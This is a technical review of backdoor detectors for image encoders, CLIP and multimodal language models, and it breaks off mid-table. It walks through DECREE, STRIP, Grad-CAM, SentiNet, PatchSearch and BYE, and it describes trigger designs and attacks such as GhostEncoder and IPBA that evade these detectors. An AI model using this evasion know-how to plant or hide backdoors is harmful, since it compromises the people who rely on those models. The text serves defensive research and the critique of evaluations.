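The clean CLIP encoders were not independent either. Feng and colleagues could not train CLIP from scratch, so they downloaded one encoder from OpenAI and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Variants of a single model are likely to get similar scores. The 22% bound therefore applies to further variants of that encoder and may not hold for CLIP encoders that others have trained on different data.

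### Where clean encoders score

Feng and colleagues plot all the scores on axes marked from 0 to 0.25 and print one clean and one backdoored example for each kind of encoder. The last column of this table gives the result of the calculation above for the false alarms in each group.

| Encoder | Clean example | Backdoored example | False alarms | Highest rate compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
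| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 2 of 30 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0 of 30 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.191 | 0.043 | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0 of 12 | 22% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0 of 12 | 22% |

The backdoored examples all score close to 0.05, while the clean ones range from 0.111 to 0.191. Clean scores also vary within a group. The ResNet-18 example scored 0.154, but two other clean encoders in that group scored below 0.1. One example per group is therefore only a rough guide to typical scores.

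Even so, the table affects how to read later attack papers. Suppose one reports that DECREE found nothing in a backdoored encoder that scored 0.12. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, 0.12 is about what a clean encoder gets, so the backdoor appears to be hidden from DECREE. For a CLIP ResNet-50, 0.12 is well below the clean example, and a defender who had scanned a few clean CLIP encoders might have become suspicious. The three encoders that DECREE missed were in this range, above the threshold but below all the clean scores.

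The gap can be wider for other architectures. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports DECREE scores for two clean CLIP models that use vision transformers instead of ResNets: 0.147 for ViT-B/32 and 0.301 for the larger ViT-L/14. A backdoored ViT-L/14 could score 0.15, half the clean model's score, and still pass the standard test.

These two figures come from a re-implementation of DECREE with slightly altered settings, including a smaller batch for the larger model, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. There is only one clean encoder of each kind, so the normal variation among clean encoders is unknown. But *Backdoor Unlearning* compares each suspect encoder with a clean one of the same architecture, which is sounder than relying on the 0.1 threshold alone.

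### An attack designed to evade DECREE

Feng and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by modifying the attack to avoid the clustering that DECREE detects. They tested the modified attack on ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.14, which passes the threshold and so evades detection, but its success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The paper's appendix gives averages over ten encoders for several strengths of the modification.

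| Strength of the modification | PL1-norm | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 99.73% | 76.22% |
| Weak | 0.084 | 93.60% | 72.95% |
| Medium | 0.140 | 69.90% | 72.48% |
| Strong | 0.276 | 31.00% | 72.08% |

They conclude that an attacker would find it quite difficult to evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. The table supports a trade-off, but evasion may reduce the success rate by less than the headline figure. The score crosses 0.1 somewhere between the weak and medium versions, so an attacker who wanted to pass only narrowly would probably keep a success rate between 70% and 94%. Even 70% is a serious backdoor, since about 10% of triggered images would land in the target class without one.

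The medium version's score of 0.14 is close to that of the clean ResNet-18 example, so a defender with clean encoders for comparison would probably not have caught it either. The strong version scored above 0.25, where the axes of the clean plots end. That might look odd to such a defender, although DECREE treats only low scores as suspicious.

The test was also small. It used one method of evasion on one small network, and the people who ran it had designed the detector. An attacker with more time could look for a method that hides the clustering with a smaller trade-off, and one experiment that didn't find such a method is weak evidence that none exists.

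### The declared scope

Feng and colleagues limit their claims to static, universal backdoors in image encoders. A static backdoor uses a fixed trigger pattern, such as a patch, and a universal one works on images of every class except the target class. Both conditions follow from DECREE's search for one small pattern that has the same effect on all images. They expect an attack success rate above 99% and do not handle text triggers.

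Within this scope, DECREE also caught CorruptEncoder, a patch-trigger attack that requires only poisoning the training data, with a score of about 0.08. In the original paper, Feng and colleagues warn that DECREE may fail outside this scope, on whole-image triggers and weak backdoors, as it did in the two cases that scored around 0.23. A whole-image attack that evades DECREE therefore confirms a known limitation, and its inventors can't claim much on that basis.

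Later results on whole-image triggers are mixed. *DeDe* (2024), which proposes a different detector, reports that DECREE fails on CTRL, whose trigger changes an image's frequencies, and on BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP encoders. It gives the same reason, that DECREE suits only patch-like triggers.

*Backdoor Unlearning* found the opposite with two other whole-image triggers, one that blends random noise into the picture and one that warps it slightly. The attacker planted both by fine-tuning CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table compares their scores with those of a patch trigger and of the clean encoders.

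| Trigger | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.147 | 0.301 |
| Small patch of noise | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Slight warp of the whole image | 0.092 | 0.044 |

DECREE would have flagged all six backdoored encoders, although the score for the warp on the smaller model was only just below the threshold. The paper describes the triggers inverted from backdoored encoders as an order of magnitude smaller than those from clean encoders. That is roughly right for the patch, but the warp on ViT-B/32 reduced the score by a factor of only 1.6.

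DECREE may therefore still detect a backdoor with a whole-image trigger. It can do so without recovering the attacker's trigger if some small pattern also makes the embeddings cluster. Whether such a pattern exists probably depends on the attack and the encoder. The two papers may disagree because they tested different attacks.

The pattern that DECREE finds may also have little to do with the attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning* includes a CLIP encoder backdoored with a third whole-image trigger, a faint wave pattern, and the target label "banana". When DECREE's pattern was added to images, both the backdoored and the clean encoder labelled them all "television", so DECREE had apparently found a weakness that CLIP already had. The backdoor showed up only when comparing the two encoders' scores for every label, where the score for "banana" had shifted the most.

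## STRIP adapted from classifiers to encoders

Neural Cleanse and DECREE inspect a model once, before anyone relies on it, whereas STRIP checks every image that arrives while the model is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed STRIP for ordinary image classifiers and for triggers that work on any image. Such a trigger overrides everything else in the picture, which helps the attacker but also lets STRIP detect it. If someone lays a random photograph over a ship with the trigger, the classifier should still answer "truck", the attacker's chosen label. If the ship has no trigger, the overlay should make the answer uncertain.

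### Blending an image and averaging the entropy

STRIP makes many copies of the incoming image and blends each one with a different clean image from a set that the defender has kept aside. Gao and colleagues used 100 copies. The classifier gives each blend a list of class probabilities, and STRIP calculates the entropy of each list, which measures how undecided the prediction is:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

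Suppose a blend gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four classes. The four terms are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, so the entropy is about 1.85 bits. If the classifier instead puts 0.97 on "truck" and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over nine other classes, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. With ten classes, entropy can range from 0 to 3.32 bits.

The image's score is the average entropy over all its blends. STRIP flags the image if the score is at or below a threshold.

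### A threshold from clean images alone

The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues score a set of clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores and set the threshold to reject a chosen share of clean images. They call this share the false rejection rate, which is another name for the false positive rate.

For one of the STRIP paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. The published value is 0.28, probably because of rounding. STRIP sets a separate threshold for each classifier this way, so it avoids the problem DECREE has with its fixed cutoff.

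The bell curve is least reliable at the low end, where the threshold lies, because entropy can't go below zero. On MNIST, Gao and colleagues got a negative threshold from the fitted curve when they tried a very low rejection rate. It is safer to set the threshold by counting how many clean images fall below it. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), which runs STRIP on pre-trained models including CLIP, sets the threshold to reject 1% of 2,000 clean images. It then tests the detector on 2,000 other clean images and 2,000 triggered ones.

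### Results on ordinary classifiers

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the MNIST images with a small square as the trigger, and none in the other four cases. They summarise this as a miss rate below 1%, which is true only of the average across the five cases.

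They also built an attack to defeat STRIP by making clean and triggered images score alike. It kept a success rate of 99.95%, and the two sets of scores overlapped. But the clean images always scored above 3.0, close to the maximum, whereas the mean for a classifier with the same trigger had been 1.11. A defender who looked at the clean scores before setting a threshold would probably have noticed this.

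Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is weaker against triggers that work only on images from certain classes. Others have also had less success with it on ordinary triggers. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), STRIP caught 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 but only 73.95% on GTSRB, where Gao and colleagues had caught all of them. The researchers were comparing STRIP with their own new method, so they had less reason to tune it.

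### Getting a prediction out of an encoder

STRIP needs class probabilities, which an encoder does not output. The simplest solution is to train a downstream classifier and run STRIP on it. However, STRIP may then miss a backdoor whose target class is not among the user's classes, as Neural Cleanse did.

A zero-shot user can get probabilities from CLIP's similarity scores. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, give the usual formula, in which s is the image's similarity to each class sentence and τ is a scaling number called the temperature:

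probability of class i = exp(sᵢ / τ) ÷ sum over all classes of exp(sⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ strongly affects the entropy. For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a truck" and 0.25 to each of nine other sentences. With τ = 0.01, the probability of "truck" is 94% and the entropy is about 0.5 bits. With τ = 0.1, the probability is 15% and the entropy is 3.3 bits. STRIP entropies from two zero-shot tests are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same temperature and the same sentences.

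*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin et al., 2023; not the Wang et al. of Neural Cleanse) proposes a variant of STRIP for encoders called STRIP-Cl. Like STRIP, it blends images and needs a downstream classifier. But it records only the predicted class of each blend, not the probabilities, and flags the input image if one class is predicted unusually often.

The difference matters because STRIP's formula measures only how confident each prediction is, not whether the predictions for different blends agree. The table shows three invented images, each blended 100 times and classified into ten classes.

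| Predictions for the 100 blends | Average of the entropies (STRIP) | Entropy of the average prediction | Wins for the commonest class (STRIP-Cl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on "truck" every time | 0.29 | 0.29 | 100 |
| 0.97 on one class, each class equally often | 0.29 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 0.4 on "truck", 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same three others every time | 1.85 | 1.85 | 100 |

An image with a working trigger should look like the top row. The middle row could be a clean image where the classifier confidently recognises whichever picture is overlaid on it, and STRIP gives it the same score as the triggered image. STRIP-Cl separates those two, but it would flag the bottom row, where the classifier leans towards "truck" without much confidence.

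The third column is there because people compute STRIP in different ways. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes it as the entropy of the average prediction, which would separate the top two rows. An attack paper that reports a STRIP result should state which version it used.

PatchProcessing cuts the suspect image into squares instead of blending it with other images. It then deletes some of the squares or shuffles them all, and counts how often the predicted label changes over repeated trials. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares.

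Deleting squares often damages a patch trigger, while a transformer can usually still recognise an ordinary picture with pieces missing. A label that changes unusually often is therefore suspicious, which reverses STRIP's reasoning. Shuffling scrambles the content of an ordinary picture, but a trigger spread over the whole image tends to survive, so a label that changes unusually rarely is suspicious, as in STRIP.

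Doan and colleagues set the two thresholds at the 90th and 10th percentiles of the clean counts, so each test can reject about a tenth of clean images, and the two together up to a fifth. On a vision transformer with a patch trigger, PatchProcessing caught 90.08% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 0.52% of clean ones. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, it caught 95.80% of triggered images but wrongly flagged 35.25% of clean ones. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls PatchProcessing the encoder version of STRIP, but PatchProcessing still needs a classifier because it counts label changes.

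### The GhostEncoder evaluation

GhostEncoder's trigger is faint noise that covers the whole image and differs from image to image. The attacker controls the encoder, as in BadEncoder. Wang and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10 and trained a small downstream classifier for each of three tasks. The table gives their results for the CIFAR-10 encoders. The baseline is the success rate with a clean encoder.

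| Attack and task | Baseline | Attack success rate | After STRIP-Cl |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 10.37% | 99.73% | 15.8% |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 5.09% | 98.64% | 14.5% |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 35.17% | 99.14% | 3.2% |
| GhostEncoder, STL-10 | 8.61% | 96.57% | 95.30% |
| GhostEncoder, GTSRB | 4.83% | 65.19% | 65.05% |
| GhostEncoder, SVHN | 20.98% | 24.41% | 24.05% |

GhostEncoder is a strong attack only on STL-10. On SVHN it raises the attack success rate about three points above the baseline, so a detector has little to find. On GTSRB it works about two thirds of the time, but accuracy on ordinary images falls from 81.84% to 64.92%, which a careful user might notice without a detector.

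BadEncoder serves as a positive control for STRIP-Cl. The same code removed most of BadEncoder's triggered images but missed nearly all of GhostEncoder's, so a broken detector did not cause the miss on STL-10.

The original STRIP has no such control. Wang and colleagues plotted its scores for BadEncoder, the data-poisoning attack of Saha and colleagues, and GhostEncoder. For the data-poisoning attack, they first raised the poisoning rate until the attack succeeded 82% of the time, so that there was a working backdoor to detect. The histograms of clean and triggered images overlapped for all three attacks. Since STRIP also failed on the other two, which use visible patches, its failure on GhostEncoder is not evidence that GhostEncoder is stealthier than they are.

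Wang and colleagues argue that STRIP fails because encoders learn without labels, which makes the boundaries between classes fuzzier and lowers the entropy of clean images. This is hard to follow, since a classifier that is unsure of the boundary normally gives predictions with higher entropy. The middle row of the earlier table suggests another explanation, that the classifier confidently recognises the overlaid pictures. That would lower the clean scores, and counting winners would solve the problem.

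The experiment can't settle this, because STRIP-Cl also changed the blending weight from equal shares to 0.9. The paper does not make clear which image gets the 0.9. The captions describe the plots for both detectors as distributions of winning labels, so the weight may be the main difference between them. Running STRIP at the new weight and STRIP-Cl at the old one would have separated the two effects.

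The table also has no false positive rates. STRIP-Cl's threshold determines how many clean images are rejected, and a threshold that rejected every image would bring every attack down to 0%. BadEncoder's fall to 15.8% is encouraging, but a reader can't tell how many clean images were rejected to achieve it. Wang and colleagues describe the bracketed numbers in their results as thresholds, but these are the drops in success rate.

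### What overlapping histograms leave out

If the histograms overlap, no threshold sorts every image correctly, but the detector can still be useful.

For a rough idea of how much can hide in an overlap, suppose that clean and triggered scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the triggered curve sits d standard deviations lower. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

true positive rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

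where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| d | Area that the two curves share | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.98 | 75% |

All four rows would look like overlapping histograms in a figure, even though the detector in the top row provides no information and the one in the bottom row stops three out of four triggered images. Reporting only that the distributions overlap therefore does not show how well a detector works.

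A paper should report both AUROC and the true positive rate at 1% false positives. AUROC measures whether the score carries any information about the trigger, so it is the metric to use when judging whether an attack hides from a detector. The true positive rate at 1% false positives measures how useful the detector would be in practice. With d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92, but at 1% false positives the detector would still miss 63% of triggered images.

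*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tests STRIP on malware classifiers with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered samples, covering both a conventional backdoor and a new attack. The AUROC was 0.801 for the conventional backdoor and below 0.486 for the new attack. The histograms for the new attack overlap, as GhostEncoder's do, but *Jigsaw Puzzle* also shows that STRIP worked moderately well on the conventional backdoor in the same setting and lost its signal with the new attack.

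Wang and colleagues could have calculated both measures from the scores they had already plotted.

### Why blending should miss faint whole-image triggers

With equal weights, a blend contains half of everything:

blend = ½ × ordinary content + ½ × change made by the trigger + ½ × other image

A white square in the corner stays bright after blending. Its pixels start at the maximum brightness of 255, so they remain between about 128 and 255 whatever the other image contains. If a whole-image trigger changes each pixel by at most 8 levels, blending halves that change to at most 4, while the other image can shift the same pixels by dozens of levels. If the encoder no longer recognises the trigger, the prediction varies with the overlaid image, as it does for a clean image.

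A trigger that differs from image to image is also less likely to work after blending, because its noise was made for the original image. Wang and colleagues say both STRIP versions fail because GhostEncoder's trigger is neither fixed nor local. Similarly, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reports clearly higher STRIP entropies on ordinary classifiers for its own triggers, which are also faint and specific to each image, than for other attacks.

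Covering the whole image is not enough to evade STRIP, though. Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon over entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and every triggered image scored below every clean one, though narrowly. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest clean score was 0.0035. Making the trigger faint was not enough either, as STRIP missed only 0.10% of images with a 90% transparent patch. Whether a trigger survives blending seems to depend on how strongly the model has learned to respond to it, which is hard to predict from the trigger's appearance.

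An informed defender could also give the suspect image more weight in the blend. This would preserve more of a faint trigger but disturb clean images less. Wang and colleagues chose their weight of 0.9 while studying patch attacks and report no other weights for GhostEncoder, so their result covers only one setting of a detector tuned for a different kind of trigger.

### The test of SSL-Cleanse

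The other defence in the GhostEncoder evaluation, *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023), works on the encoder itself. It groups the embeddings of unlabelled images into clusters, which stand in for the missing classes. It then searches for a trigger that moves other images into each cluster, much as Neural Cleanse does for each class. An encoder counts as backdoored if one cluster's trigger is unusually small in area or unusually weak. The second criterion covers whole-image triggers such as CTRL's. If it finds a backdoor, SSL-Cleanse retrains the encoder to remove it. In tests on 1,200 encoders, the average detection rate on ImageNet-100 was 82.2%, and the retraining reduced the average attack success rate to 0.3% without much loss of accuracy.

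Wang and colleagues skipped the trigger search and tested only the repair stage, using GhostEncoder's real triggers to give the defence its best chance.

| Task | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 76.28% | 24.05% | 96.57% | 7.75% |
| GTSRB | 64.92% | 5.90% | 65.19% | 0.00% |
| SVHN | 55.98% | 52.11% | 24.41% | 24.13% |

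They conclude that SSL-Cleanse is no use against GhostEncoder because it ruins the encoder. The STL-10 and GTSRB figures support that for this run. But for BadEncoder they give no accuracy after repair, only a plot in which its triggered images move away from the target class. If BadEncoder's accuracy also collapsed, the problem would lie in how they ran the repair. Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse for data-poisoning attacks, and GhostEncoder is not one. SSL-Cleanse's detector has not been tested on a GhostEncoder encoder.

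Wang and colleagues add that DECREE cannot detect GhostEncoder, because the triggers vary between images and the success rate is below the 99% that DECREE relies on. They state that GhostEncoder has a higher PL1-norm than the patch attacks but do not report the value, although a DECREE scan of such a small encoder takes only seconds.

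## Grad-CAM heatmaps used as a backdoor test

Grad-CAM only produces a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the output, whereas STRIP scores each image and uses a threshold to reach a verdict. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to explain classifiers. Backdoor researchers adopted it because a classifier that labels a ship as a truck when there is a white square in the corner should be relying on the square, so the heatmap should highlight that corner.

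### Computing a heatmap

Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks such as ResNets. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map responds to one kind of visual feature, and each cell corresponds to one area of the picture. To explain a class, Grad-CAM takes four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the class's score with respect to every cell, which measures how much the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
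2. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero, because those cells count against the class.

heatmap = max(0, w₁ × map 1 + w₂ × map 2 + …)

Suppose a classifier has two 2-by-2 feature maps and receives an image of a ship with a white square in the bottom right corner. Map 1 responds to bright squares and map 2 to ships' hulls. For the class "truck", the gradients on map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The gradients on map 2 are −0.4, −0.2, 0 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2. For the class "ship", the weights are −0.3 for map 1 and 0.6 for map 2.

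| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap for "truck" | Heatmap for "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM heatmap for "truck" highlights the white square, but the heatmap for "ship", from the same picture and classifier, highlights the hull and looks normal.

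The last step stretches the grid over the image, so the heatmap is coarse. A 14-by-14 grid on a 224-by-224 image has cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

A Grad-CAM heatmap shows which parts of an image support a class, but not whether that evidence is suspicious. A clean classifier would also highlight the bottom right corner if a truck were there. Using Grad-CAM as a detector therefore requires an added decision rule.

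For an encoder, the class scores usually come from a downstream classifier, as with STRIP, but Grad-CAM can use any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to image captions, for example, and a zero-shot user could apply it to the similarity between an image and a sentence.

### SentiNet's decision rule

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector around Grad-CAM for attacks that use a small object and work on any image. It checks each incoming image as follows:

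1. Compute the heatmap for the predicted class and keep the area where it exceeds 15% of its maximum.
2. Classify separate pieces of the image to find other classes that may be present, and remove the areas that support those classes too. In a face classifier, this separates the trigger from the face.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many change to the suspect class.
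4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the classifier's average confidence.

Step 4 is included because a large region can change predictions just by covering the object. If noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident but the region itself changes most predictions, the region's content must be responsible.

The threshold comes from clean images alone, as in STRIP. Chou and colleagues plot the two measurements for clean images, fit a curve along the outer edge of the points, and flag any image whose point lies too far beyond it.

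| Network | Attack | Attacked images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Backdoor with a square trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs | Backdoor with a yellow flower as the trigger | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Printed adversarial patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

An adversarial patch is a pattern that fools a clean network, so only the top two rows concern backdoors. The published average detection rate of 96.22% includes adversarial patches and counts the face network twice, once for each of two noise patterns. The average for the two backdoored networks, counting each once, is 92.1%.

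Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on road signs to a coarser heatmap, with a 12-by-12 grid instead of 16-by-16, which makes the extracted region include unrelated parts of the image. If they are right, heatmap resolution matters a lot to this kind of detector.

SentiNet's developers also tried to defeat it. Noise across the whole image could reproduce a chosen heatmap, but they set this case aside because SentiNet covers only local attacks. Noise confined to a patch affected only the heatmap around the patch. When they designed patches to both fool the classifier and stay out of the heatmap, only about 10% of attempts succeeded.

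That is encouraging, but the patches attacked a clean network. An attacker who trains the encoder can also change how it responds to the trigger. Chou and colleagues set aside the case that includes whole-image triggers, and they acknowledge that large patches are also hard to detect. Some large, partly transparent patches went undetected and still fooled the network 90% of the time.

### Replacing classes with clusters

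*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to encoders. Its method, PatchSearch, searches the pre-training data for doctored images. It trains an encoder on the suspect data, sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and uses the clusters in place of classes. Grad-CAM then highlights the parts of an image that most influenced its cluster assignment.

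PatchSearch cuts out the 60-by-60-pixel window where the heatmap is strongest, pastes it onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the source image's cluster. To save time, it scores only about 6% of the data, concentrating on the most suspicious clusters. It then trains a small classifier on the 20 highest-scoring patches to find the remaining poisoned images.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on the data-poisoning attack of Saha and colleagues, with about 127,000 images. PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the doctored images, but only 48% to 60% of the images it removed were doctored. Because doctored images made up at most 1% of the data, it still removed fewer than 1% of the clean ones. Retraining a vision transformer on the remaining images cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to 0.8% and hardly changed clean accuracy.

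PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from a clean dataset but only 1,100 to 2,400 from the poisoned ones. The number of removed images therefore doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned. A person could instead inspect the 20 top-ranked images, since more than 96% of those were doctored in the poisoned datasets.

PatchSearch needs the pre-training data, which people who download an encoder rarely have. It also assumes the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the images, and it works poorly against weak attacks. On one type of encoder, where the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, Tejankar and colleagues found the backdoor too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so they filtered the data with a different model.

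SentiNet and PatchSearch both use the heatmap only to select a candidate region. They then paste that region onto other images and base their verdict on the result.

### Attention maps and BYE

Transformers offer another kind of heatmap, made from attention weights, which determine how much each small square of the image, called a token, contributes to the next step. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to find poisoned images. Its method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), is for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text.

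BYE first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data. For each image, it records how the model's attention is spread over the image tokens as it starts its answer, and calculates the entropy of that attention in each layer. In LLaVA, one of the models, attention spread evenly over all 576 image tokens has an entropy of 9.2 bits, compared with 3.2 bits if it is spread evenly over only nine. A small trigger that captures the model's attention should therefore lower the entropy.

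BYE keeps the layers where the entropies form two well-separated groups, averages each image's entropy over those layers, and removes the images in the lower group. It needs no clean data to set a threshold.

Rong and colleagues put a small black square in 10% of the training images and tested two models on four tasks. BYE found 80% to 99.8% of the poisoned images, and 92% to 99.9% of the images it removed were poisoned. When several triggers were spread over each poisoned image, the share of removed images that were poisoned fell to 79%.

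Huang and colleagues list BYE among the defences for vision encoders, but it examines attention in the language model. The backdoor in these experiments comes from the fine-tuning data, so the results do not show whether BYE would detect a backdoor already in the encoder.

The signal also depends on the trigger being small. *TCAP* (2026) points out that attention confined to a few tokens can't have high entropy, but that other kinds of trigger cause no significant drop in entropy. Huang and colleagues likewise found that concentrated attention does not reveal a trigger blended over the whole image, so their detector tracks how the embedding changes as it masks more and more of the image.

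BYE averages attention over a layer's heads, the parallel units that each calculate their own weights, so it could miss a trigger that captures only some of them. *DetectViT* (2026) instead measures how much attention entropy varies between heads. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses the entropy of a vision-language model's attention to the image to judge whether the model as a whole is backdoored.

Judging a model by its Grad-CAM heatmaps may be hard without the trigger, because a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on clean inputs. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared clean and backdoored language models on clean text and found no consistent difference in their average attention entropy, though this may not carry over to images.

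### How far to trust a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM highlights the areas that a network relies on. They covered up parts of 2,510 images, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order all areas identically and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.254. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of three other methods, but still a weak match.

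They also used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. The network got the class right for 69.6% of the images, but both the class and the box right for only 43.5%, so the box was wrong for more than a third of the correctly classified images. The highlighted area is therefore only a rough guide to where an object, or a trigger, is. Some of the heatmaps with wrong boxes may still have shown correctly what the network used, since a network can recognise a dog from its head alone.

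Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues is more worrying for backdoor detection. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network was more than 99.99% confident it showed an airliner, but the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust. For a defender, it means that a heatmap can look normal while the prediction is wrong, if it explains the true class and not the predicted one. The "ship" column in the invented example shows the same thing.

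Backdoors are useful for testing heatmaps because the researcher knows where the trigger is. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses them to evaluate explanation methods. *Illuminating the Black Box* (2025) quantifies the attention that Grad-CAM shows on the trigger to check whether a repair has removed a backdoor. The 2025 test covers only one small network on CIFAR-10 and one trigger, a 4-by-4 white square, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could design a trigger to evade the test.

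### Heatmaps side by side in attack papers

Attack papers often show heatmaps from a clean and a backdoored model side by side and point out how similar they look, without giving a decision rule. *DSBA* (2026), an attack on encoders, reports "high similarity" and concludes that it evades detection based on Grad-CAM. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) draws the same conclusion about its own attack because the backdoored model's heatmaps are indistinguishable from a clean model's.

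A few images are not enough to show that the trigger doesn't light up in Grad-CAM heatmaps. If it lit up in one image out of five, six randomly chosen images would all look normal about 26% of the time, and the images in a figure may not have been chosen at random. A paper should state how many images were examined and how they were chosen.

Each heatmap should be labeled with the class it explains. If a backdoored model classifies an image of a ship with the trigger as "truck", the heatmap should be for "truck". A heatmap for "ship" could look normal even if the trigger is an obvious patch.

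A similarity score would replace the reader's impression with a number. For a patch trigger, the score could be the share of the heatmap that falls on the patch. For a whole-image trigger, it could be the correlation between the clean and backdoored models' heatmaps, reported alongside the same correlation for two separately trained clean models to show how much similarity to expect.

The most useful addition would be a positive control, such as BadEncoder run through the same code. If the heatmap doesn't highlight BadEncoder's white-square trigger either, the figure is not evidence that the new attack is stealthy. For whole-image triggers, even a clear difference between the two attacks would mostly confirm a known limit of Grad-CAM, as with DECREE.

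Grad-CAM heatmaps are still worth including as illustrations because they can quickly show the reader what a trigger does. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses them to show attention moving from a traffic sign towards the trigger, then back to the sign once the paper's proposed defence has removed the trigger.

When Selvaraju and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, heatmaps suggested that it was relying on face and hairstyle. They found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. An attack paper could follow this example by using heatmaps to suggest why its trigger is hard to find, then running SentiNet on the new attack, a patch attack and clean images to test the explanation.

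## A 2025 attack paper that used all four detectors

The 2025 paper introducing IPBA (Imperceptible Perturbation Backdoor Attack) tests the attack with Neural Cleanse, DECREE, STRIP and Grad-CAM and concludes that it evades all four. IPBA targets federated self-supervised learning, in which several parties, called clients, each train a copy of an encoder on their own images and a server averages the copies. One of the five clients is malicious. It uses a small neural network to make a faint change across each whole image, different for every image, so that the shared encoder gives the altered images embeddings like the attack target's.

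The trigger is faint. In five of the six cases below, the published signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical change of about 4 to 7 brightness levels out of 255. In the sixth, the CIFAR-10 encoder aimed at STL-10, the typical change is about 20 levels.

| Pre-training data | Downstream task | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse index | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 96.11% | 1.11 | 0.26 |
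| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 93.68% | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.83% | 1.32 | 0.19 |
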